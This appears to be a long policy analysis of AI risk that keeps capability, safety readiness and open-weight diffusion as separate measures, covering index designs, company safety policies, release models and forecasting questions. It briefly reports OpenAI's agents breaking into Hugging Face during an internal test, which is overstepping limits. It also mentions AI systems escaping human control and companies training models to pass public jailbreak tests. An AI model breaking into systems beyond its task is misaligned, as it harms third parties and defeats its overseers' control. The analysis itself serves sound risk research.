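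Q16 scheduled a practice round for September 2026 and its first full round for October, but doesn't appear to have published a result yet. Its figure would cover only capability, so a better model and a weaker filter wouldn't offset each other in it. A panel could also agree unanimously on a total while capability and readiness moved in opposite directions, so the amount of disagreement among experts doesn't show whether the measures diverge.

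### Designs that limit compensation

Several compromises exist between a plain average and three separate figures. The simplest is to print the component scores beside the combined number. Others change the formula so that a good score can't fully offset a bad one.

A *worst-score rule* takes the most dangerous of the three scores as the total. World X scores 0.9 because of its capability, World Y 0.6 because of diffusion, and World Z 0.9 because it lacks protections. Unlike an equal-weight average, the rule separates Y from X and Z. X and Z still tie, but a publisher could distinguish them by labeling their scores "0.9, capability" and "0.9, readiness".

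The rule's weakness is that it ignores every change below the worst score. Suppose capability scores 0.6, lack of readiness 0.5 and diffusion 0.4. If a developer publishes a strong model and diffusion rises to 0.6, the combined score stays at 0.6. An average would rise from 0.50 to 0.57.

The choice of scale can also determine which score is worst. A four-month lag gives diffusion a score of 0.67 if the scale ends at 12 months and 0.83 if it ends at 24. If capability scores 0.75, capability sets the total on the 12-month scale and diffusion sets it on the 24-month scale.

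Da Silva Vieira and colleagues trace the idea to Liebig's law of the minimum in agriculture, by which the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth. Extra nitrogen does nothing for a field that lacks phosphorus. The idea is plausible for wellbeing, since a high income can't make up for having no clean air. But if harm requires a capable model, weak protections and easy access together, the scarcest of the three limits the harm. The builder should then use the *lowest* danger score, which makes Y, at 0.5, much more dangerous than X and Z, at 0.1 each.

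Another option is to publish a range. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) proposed this for measuring how well European countries reuse and recycle materials. One end of the range is the average across dimensions and the other is the score on the worst dimension, so a wide range indicates an uneven result. On the danger scale, X and Z would both run from 0.53 to 0.90 and Y from 0.53 to 0.60. Readers would know to look more closely at X and Z, but they wouldn't know what to look for.

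A *penalty for imbalance* puts the same warning into the total. The Adjusted Mazziotta-Pareto Index, a method that Italy uses in its official wellbeing statistics, starts from the average and adjusts it according to how unequal the scores are. For a danger index, where higher is worse, the builder would add the penalty:

danger index = M + S² / M

Here M is the average of the three scores and S is their standard deviation. X and Z both score 0.74, and Y scores 0.54.

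Adjusting for uneven scores can go badly wrong for AI. Suppose capability and diffusion both score 0.6 and lack of readiness scores 0.2, which gives an index of 0.54. If companies then perfect their protections, lack of readiness falls to 0, but the index rises to 0.60 because the scores are less even. On a scale from 70 to 130 instead of 0 to 1, the same improvement lowers the index from 99.3 to 97.1. There is a reasonable case for balance between health, education and income, but nobody should want weaker protections just to bring lack of readiness level with the other two scores.

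*Minimum standards* set a separate requirement for each measure, and no strength elsewhere can make up for a failure. A builder has to state these requirements explicitly, as an example from the review's invented data shows. One country had perfect environmental scores but zeros for life expectancy, education and income, and a method that compares countries in pairs, with no minimum standards, still ranked it fifth out of ten.

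For AI, the standards would probably have to depend on one another, because protections that suit a weak model may not suit a strong one. A government might require readiness to score at least as high as capability, on scales designed to be comparable. It might also require diffusion to stay below 0.5 once capability exceeds 0.8. World X would meet the readiness standard but fail on diffusion, World Z would fail on readiness, and World Y would meet both.

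| Design | World X | World Y | World Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Worst score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Range from average to worst score | 0.53 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.90 |
| Average with penalty for imbalance | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Minimum standards | Fails on diffusion | Meets both | Fails on readiness |

Only the last row separates World X from World Z without a further label, because it shows which requirement a world has failed, and so where its government should act. However, a pass-or-fail result does not show changes that stay on one side of the line. If World Z raised its readiness from 0.1 to 0.5, it would still fail. Governments would also have to agree on where to draw the lines, which is as much a value judgement as choosing weights.

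Da Silva Vieira and colleagues set nine conditions for a good wellbeing index, and none of the methods they reviewed met all nine. They recommend a mixture, with vetoes for the essentials. Their suggestion to use the median to spot critical shortfalls would suit AI less well. In their trial, the median ranked the country with the worst possible environmental scores sixth out of ten, higher than most methods did. With only three measures, the median would leave out the most dangerous score.

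They would also use simple averages only at the lower levels of an index, where the indicators have more in common. For AI, an index builder could then combine benchmarks within capability, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with its own method, but could not average capability with readiness and diffusion.

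## How capability, readiness and diffusion affect one another

Capability, safety readiness and open-weight diffusion affect one another. A more capable model needs stronger protection, publishing its weights removes part of that protection, and the same weights can help defenders. A developer may also lower its own requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model. One objection to reporting the three measures separately is that separate charts hide these interactions. But the effects take time and some counteract others, so to follow them a reader needs to know which measure changed first and by how much, which a combined total doesn't show.

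*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". A government therefore can't say how well its hospitals have adapted until it has stated what AI can do and who has it.

### More capable models need more protection

Companies' safety policies formalize this link by tying the safeguards they require to a model's capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High capability level, and even during development for a model at the Critical level. Requiring them during development makes sense because models can do harm before they are deployed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal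 test. Eleven of the twelve policies also cover the security of model weights, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring.

These rules only work if the company can tell which level a model has reached. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still couldn't rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that getting a clear answer with current methods might soon be difficult or impossible. As models become more capable, they therefore need more protection, and it becomes harder to determine how much. A company in this position has to either apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution or accept a risk it can't measure.

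### What an open release removes

Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, have examined how these rules apply to open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which risk controls in an existing set work only if the developer runs the model. A host can filter requests, check who its customers are and watermark generated images.

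Some safeguards stay in a model's weights when it is released, but most of them are fragile. Users can unintentionally damage a model's safety training by training it further on ordinary data. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid this. Filtering out dangerous material before training works better, because users can't restore an ability the model never learned. However, they can still supply the missing information through a search tool. OpenAI's partial filtering of biological data for gpt-oss also made little difference.

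Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They give several reasons:

- Anyone can run the model anywhere, without a host to catch misuse.
- The model reaches every kind of user at once. Unskilled users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish the result.
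- Skilled users can train the model further, so the developer has to judge it by the most they could get out of it.

Suppose a company will host models that score up to 70 on a test of hacking skill, because its monitoring stops most misuse. Without monitoring, it considers 60 the highest safe score. If retraining can add 10 points, it should only publish the weights of models that score 50 or less. These numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues give none. They recommend an overall judgement that also considers society's defences, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, once hospitals and software firms are better prepared.

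The size of the reduction depends on how good the host's protections were. A company that barely monitors its customers loses little protection by publishing the weights, so it has less reason to set a lower limit for open release. But it may have been too lenient with its hosted models.

Tse and colleagues also recommend only light checks on open models well below the closed frontier. This fits less well with the argument, because a model can be a year behind the frontier and still be able to attack a hospital. They partly address this by telling developers to review whether a series of small increases has changed the right threshold.

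Z.ai is known for its open-weight models, so its support for stricter limits on open weights has some credibility. However, the framework is general advice to developers and doesn't commit Z.ai to a particular limit.

### How open weights equip defenders

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name them.

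Hugging Face's staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials mentioned in the log never left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack and reconstruct it with open models before the two companies' security teams made contact.

Z.ai had published the weights less than a month before the attack, so diffusion had improved one defender's readiness within weeks. CAISI had treated GLM-5.2's failure to refuse any exploit task as a weakness, but a model that refused to handle attack code would have been useless to Hugging Face. The closed models' safeguards made them less dangerous in criminals' hands but also less useful to a victim.

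Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose a model they can run privately and test it before they need it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) suggests that providers instead give identified emergency teams special access and log everything they do. Commey also points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed compared with the staff who used it.

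One success also doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every route into a system. Defenders also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems most likely to be attacked. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

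### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can start work as soon as they learn what a closed model can do, without waiting for open weights. The adaptation buffer is the time they then have before malicious users gain the same capability. The policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to match over time, so trying to keep it out of everyone's hands would become steadily more intrusive. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

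Suppose defenders need nine months to deploy a defence, such as replacing vulnerable software in hospitals. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months on cyber tests. If defenders start when the closed model appears and attackers can use the open model as soon as it is released, the defence arrives five months late with a four-month lag and two months late with a seven-month lag.

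Both assumptions can be wrong, so it helps to include them in the formula:

months late = start + deployment − lag − set-up

*Start* is how many months the defenders begin after the closed model's release, and is negative if they begin before it. *Set-up* is how long attackers need to turn the open model into a working attack. A negative result means the defence is ready in time.

| Change to the example | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
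|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months late | 2 months late |
| Defenders start 3 months earlier | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| Defenders start 2 months later | 7 months late | 4 months late |
| Attackers need 2 months to set up | 3 months late | On time |
| Deployment takes 6 months | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| Attackers can misuse the closed model from its release | 9 months late | 9 months late |

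An early start is realistic if developers give a clear warning. Toner notes that OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. She starts the buffer for that ability at such a warning, before any model fully has it. Better capability forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer even if the open-weight lag stays the same. The other way is to delay the capability's spread, and Toner supports a modest delay for this purpose.

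A late start by defenders is at least as realistic. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that bureaucracy and security checks may slow government cyber agencies' adoption of AI, and that even well-resourced companies won't necessarily move in time if left to the market. The developer may also limit access to the closed model, so most defenders learn what it can do but can't use it to find their own weaknesses. They can still begin work that doesn't need the model. Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack.

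Estimating exposure from the average deployment time can give too low a figure. If half the hospitals finish in six months and the other half in twelve, the average is nine months. With a seven-month lag, the first half are ready in time and the second half are exposed for five months, an average of 2.5 months per hospital. If every hospital took nine months, the average exposure would be only two months. The figures differ because one hospital's early finish doesn't reduce another's exposure.

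The threat also changes while defenders work. After nine months, they have a defence against the closed model that existed when they started. If the lag has stayed at four to seven months, the best open models by then match closed models released two to five months after that one, so a defence built only for the original model may no longer be enough. Toner accepts that very fast progress could make buffers too short, and that new techniques could suddenly make published models much better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse and doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

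This calculation combines capability, defence and diffusion without a danger index, which resolves the objection about interaction. With a joint forecast of how fast defenders work and how long the lag lasts, it could be extended to give the probability that a defence arrives in time.

### Whom withholding a model delays

The buffer treats attackers as one group that has to wait for open weights. Commey's welfare model, a mathematical comparison of the benefits and harms of different release policies, drops that assumption. It has three groups:

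- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
- *Opportunistic adversaries* have few resources and mostly depend on easy public access.
- *Defenders* are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems.

If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for an adequate substitute. Each group has a rate, λ, which sets its chance of finding one in any short period, however long it has already searched. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. Access is worth more now than later, so he discounts the future at a rate ρ, which he sets at 0.35 a year. A group's expected access while the model is withheld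 is then

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This gives the adversaries 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.90, so withholding the model leaves the adversaries about two months ahead. The main result is that withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

The same rates can be used to estimate who gains from a release. After a year of withholding, about 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would be expected to have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start of that year would also have given the capability to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. But opportunistic adversaries would gain nearly the full benefit, because they have almost no other route to a comparable model. Sophisticated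 adversaries would also gain more than defenders if defenders were the faster group at finding substitutes. With rates of 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 3.7 times as much capability to these adversaries as to defenders after a year.

Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish. He compares four policies, counting misuse, benefits to other users and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. He repeats the comparison under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

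| Policy | Welfare with starting values | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Public weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards are worth including in open weights even though experts can remove them, because they discourage casual misuse. The starting assumption is that they prevent 62% of it. Restricted access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

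Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data, so the percentages aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, restricted access is best in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%. The model is therefore much more useful for identifying which facts a release decision depends on than for making the decision.

It also gives the chance that selected defenders deploy a defence before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the earlier example, with an average deployment time of nine months, the chance is 31% if the public release comes after four months and 43% if it comes after seven. In the simpler calculation, the defence always arrived late. The model gives higher chances because it assumes constant rates, which mean that many defenders finish very early, 36% of them within four months. That seems doubtful for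 hospitals, which have to test and install software in a certain order. Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested repairs rather than to a fixed date.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That suits theft or private purchases but not open-weight diffusion, because when Z.ai publishes a model, both groups can download it on the same day.

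### Release lag, switching time and deployment

Commey distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The *release lag* is the time between two models' release dates. The time an actor needs to switch to a substitute depends on that actor's money, skills and contacts. A deployed attack or defence comes later, after somebody has turned the model's output into something that works on real systems.

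The same release lag can therefore affect organisations very differently. A state agency that steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model, while a small hospital may have to wait long after the open release because it can't run the model. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A hosting company can shorten the hospital's wait by running the model for it, if the company accepts both the hospital's data and the work.

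Deployment is just as uneven. A model may write a repair for a software flaw in minutes, but the repair protects nobody until maintainers have checked it and users have installed it. Likewise, an attacker still has to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes reports of flaws found with AI to defenders of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Without them, nobody can say whether nine months is a reasonable estimate for deployment.

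### When a rival's release lowers the requirement

A developer's restraint protects the public less if a rival releases a similar model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The more careful company loses customers and may prevent little harm, so it has an incentive to relax its rules.

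Whether a rival's release can affect a company's safety thresholds depends on the baseline its policy uses to measure danger. In the versions METR compared, Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A Meta model doesn't meet that condition if a rival's model already enables the same attack. OpenAI's High threshold for biology instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's comparable threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change either baseline.

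Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. That last condition is easy to meet if the rival has published its weights, because almost any working safeguard on a hosted model is stronger than one that users can remove.

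Anthropic's policy has changed more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the protections required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

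Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July.

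A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the most capable models may end up with weaker protections than before. But when several companies make their restraint depend on the others' restraint, each can cite the others as a reason to continue.

The change also links Anthropic's readiness to its rivals' capability. A competitor that catches up could remove Anthropic's reason to pause, even if Anthropic's own model and safeguards stayed the same. When a company relaxes its rules, an assessor should therefore record which release, if any, it cited as the reason.

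A combined index could show the effects of one open release as a single unexplained rise. Suppose a release raises diffusion from 0.4 to 0.6, and a closed developer responds by weakening its protections, which lowers readiness from 0.7 to 0.6. The equal-weight danger index rises by 0.10, and a third of that comes from the developer's response. Separate, dated figures would show that diffusion rose before readiness fell.

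## Forecasting the three measures separately and together

Forecasting how capability, readiness and diffusion will combine requires first forecasting each of them. The organisers of a large public survey and of a standing expert panel have asked many questions about capability and the effects of AI, but few about protections or open weights.

### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part before the survey closed on 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.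 Epoch AI later compared the forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | Capability | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Capability | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
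| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Capability | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI cyber risk level rises to Medium | Capability | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI autonomy risk level rises to Medium | Capability | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI weapons risk level rises to High | Capability | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI persuasion risk level rises to High | Capability | Medium | 40% likely | Void |
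| Combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue × 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Other | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | Other | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The four questions about OpenAI concern capability, although they use the risk levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. The level in question is the one before OpenAI applies any safeguards, so a rise to High means that the model has become more dangerous, whether or not its filters work. With these four included, nine of the eleven questions concern capability, and none concerns readiness or diffusion.

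The median forecasts for the benchmarks were fairly good, although luck helped with FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their forecasts were much too low, while those made afterwards were slightly too high, and the combined median was almost exactly right.

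Respondents did worse on Cybench, partly because many of them expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. They also forecast only about half the annualised revenue that the three companies reached. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from outside the benchmarks. Forecasters of safety readiness will have the same problem, because testers have seldom measured the same protection in the same way over several years.

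The forecasting record on OpenAI's risk levels depends on how one question is resolved. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework, dropped persuasion and redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they wouldn't be able to resolve the weapons question. Epoch AI nevertheless counts it as a Yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. If it is a Yes, the three resolved median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question the score is 0.14, which is respectable.

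The organisers chose similar subjects for the following year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people with a task) and public opinion.

### Expert panels and forecasting websites

The Forecasting Research Institute has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. It puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The first three rounds covered AI progress in general, scientific discovery and adoption, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

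The spring 2026 round was largely about capability. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasts in an earlier round were further off. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the round closed in December 2025, though on only 15 problems.

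The next round, in May and June 2026, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The round also included a clear readiness question, on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round on benefits such as longer lives and economic growth.

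None of the headline results from these rounds is a forecast of the open-weight lag or of how well a safeguard works. These rounds don't include everything the institute has asked, as it has run others, including one on security and geopolitics. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, its staff explained that they do much of their work on risk in separate projects because they want respondents who know a particular danger well. One of these projects, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about both biological risk and safeguards.

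Forecasting websites let users write questions, so their coverage is more varied. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* repeats the survey's questions, but only three to five people had answered most of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest on Metaculus includes a readiness question on whether the United States will enact an AI safety law or executive order that year. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has several questions on diffusion, including one on whether OpenAI will release another open model.

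In these exercises, people ask about readiness and diffusion less often than about capability. The sample is too small to show that this is true of AI forecasting in general.

### Writing questions with a clear answer

Bettors on Manifold at one point gave a 72% chance that open-source AI would "remain at least one year behind proprietary AI". Yet most of the lags that AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI have measured are well under a year. The bettors may have been wrong or had a different gap in mind, and the question's headline doesn't include a test that would show which.

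A good question therefore comes with *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who foresee an event correctly and still lose their bet on a technicality in these rules. The following invented questions name a test or tester, a standard and a date:

- *Capability*: Will any model have a score of at least 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 31 December 2027?
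- *Readiness*: Will the national cybersecurity agency find that at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals installed the fixes for critical software flaws within 14 days, in the last three months of 2027?
- *Diffusion*: Will anyone be able to download the weights of a model with an ECI score of at least 180 on 31 December 2027?

A score of 180 is hard enough to reach that the questions are worth asking. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so at 14 points a year the best closed model would reach 180 around August 2027. With a lag of four to six months, an open-weight model would follow between December 2027 and February 2028, so the diffusion question could resolve either way. A forecaster who cares mainly about cyberattacks could use Epoch AI's cyber index instead.

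The rules also have to cover changes to the test. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises the index. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person settling the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. This is sensible but leaves a lot to one person's judgement.

Even measuring capability depends on many other details, as the AI 2025 survey shows. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's first reported result on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts, and the rules allowed one. They fixed Cybench to its original 40 tasks, but OSWorld's creators changed most of its tasks during the year. For FrontierMath, the starting score was OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose own tests had given o3 about 19%.

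Diffusion forecasts should count a model as released on the day anyone can download its weights, rather than the day the developer announces it.

If no suitable test exists, a panel can vote on the answer, but this changes what people are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030, and reported the answers as the probabilities of each. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that these are different quantities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid even though she puts its probability at zero. The institute corrected its wording. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that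 can be scored.

### Why readiness is hardest to settle

Epoch AI will probably publish ECI scores in 2027 whether or not anyone forecasts them. The hospital question can be resolved only if an agency agrees to run the audit, hospitals give it access, and the agency publishes the result. Someone who writes a readiness question may therefore have to arrange the measurement as well.

A fixed standard can also become outdated before the deadline as AI models improve. If attackers needed only two days to exploit a newly published flaw, hospitals that installed fixes within 14 days would pass the audit and still be unprotected. The question could instead require hospitals to install fixes faster than the best open-weight model produces exploits on a named test, but forecasters would then have to predict capability, diffusion and readiness in a single answer.

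Government decisions are easier to observe than protection, so forecasters often use them as a substitute. The expert panel's release question, which covered only restrictions on a model's first release, shows the difficulty with this. On 12 June 2026, two days after the round closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but a reader who saw only "No" would miss a major government intervention. Conversely, a question about new laws would resolve to Yes on the day a weak law passed, even if no company had to change anything.

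Some readiness questions can use an existing standard. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) forecasts how well AI companies will protect their secrets, using an extended version of the security levels developed by the research organisation RAND. This gives everyone the same definitions, but it doesn't make a company's actual level public, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their security weaknesses.

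*Long list of AI questions* separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could settle with reasonable effort, but calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary". More effort or money can move a question from the second group to the first. If an agency audited hospitals every year, for example, the readiness question would be about as easy to settle as one about a benchmark.

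### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, as economists call the temptation to improve a figure without improving what it stands for, applies to separate measures as well as combined indices. Epoch AI notes that many companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified and that some people's job is to raise the score. Forecasters who expected rapid progress on the benchmark gave this as a reason, so they were forecasting the companies' effort on one test as well as their models' general ability to program.

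Companies can also have a reason to keep a score low or unpublished, as the Cybench forecasters expected. If a government restricted open-weight models that scored 180 or more ECI points, a developer might tune a model to score 179. The developer could also discourage testing, since Epoch AI needs at least four suitable benchmark results to place a model on the index.

Readiness is especially easy to distort because the people under assessment often hold the evidence. A hospital that had to install critical fixes within 14 days could meet the deadline by classifying fewer flaws as critical. A company could train its model to refuse the exact prompts in a public jailbreak test without making it any harder to misuse with different wording.

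Assessors can make the test harder to game by choosing hospitals at random, keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly. They should also check for likely side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests. Each precaution makes a forecasting question harder to write, because forecasters need to know the standard in advance without companies learning the test.

### Three probabilities and one combination

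Suppose a forecaster gives each of these events a probability of 0.5:

- The best model passes a dangerous capability threshold.
- Protections against its misuse are inadequate.
- Its developer publishes the weights.

If the three events each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. But they could easily be related. For example, the future might hold either an unrestrained race that brings about all three events or an international agreement that prevents them all, with equal probability. Each event would still have a probability of 0.5, but so would all three together.

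Now imagine that governments strengthen protections whenever a model passes the threshold and neglect them whenever none does. Dangerous capability and inadequate protection never occur together, so the combination has a probability of 0. The three separate forecasts are the same in both cases. In general, if the separate probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the combination can have any probability in this range:

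max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

The range is narrower when the events are nearly certain. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of all three lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Assuming independence can cause a larger relative error when the events are rare. If each has a probability of 0.1, independence gives 0.001, but the true figure could be as high as 0.1, which is 100 times larger.

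Even knowing how each pair of events is related isn't enough to determine the probability that all three happen. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the events "first coin heads", "second coin heads" and "exactly one head" each have a probability of 0.5, and any two of them are independent, but all three can never happen together.

Forecasts of separate measures can still help to identify plausible futures. For *Future Indices*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked a crowd to forecast individual figures, such as US military spending on AI research. It then compared the answers with past trends to see which scenarios looked most likely. This is a reasonable way to narrow down the scenarios, but estimating the probability of a particular combination of outcomes requires further questions.

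### A sequence of conditional questions

A forecaster can calculate the probability of the combination if each of her answers takes the earlier events as given. Let C stand for a model reaching 180 on the ECI, D for an open-weight model reaching 180, and U for hospitals failing the audit. Then

P(C, D and U) = P(C) × P(D given C) × P(U given C and D)

With invented answers, the sequence looks like this:

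| Question | Answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model reach 180 by the end of 2027? | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| If so, will an open-weight model also reach 180 by then? | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| If both happen, will the hospitals fail the audit? | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The combination has a probability of 0.28. Suppose that, knowing nothing about the models, the forecaster would give the hospitals a 0.5 chance of failing. Multiplying her three separate probabilities, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, would give only 0.16. This is too low partly because it counts capability twice, since an open-weight model can't reach 180 unless some model does. It also ignores her view that hospitals are more likely to fail if such a model is public.

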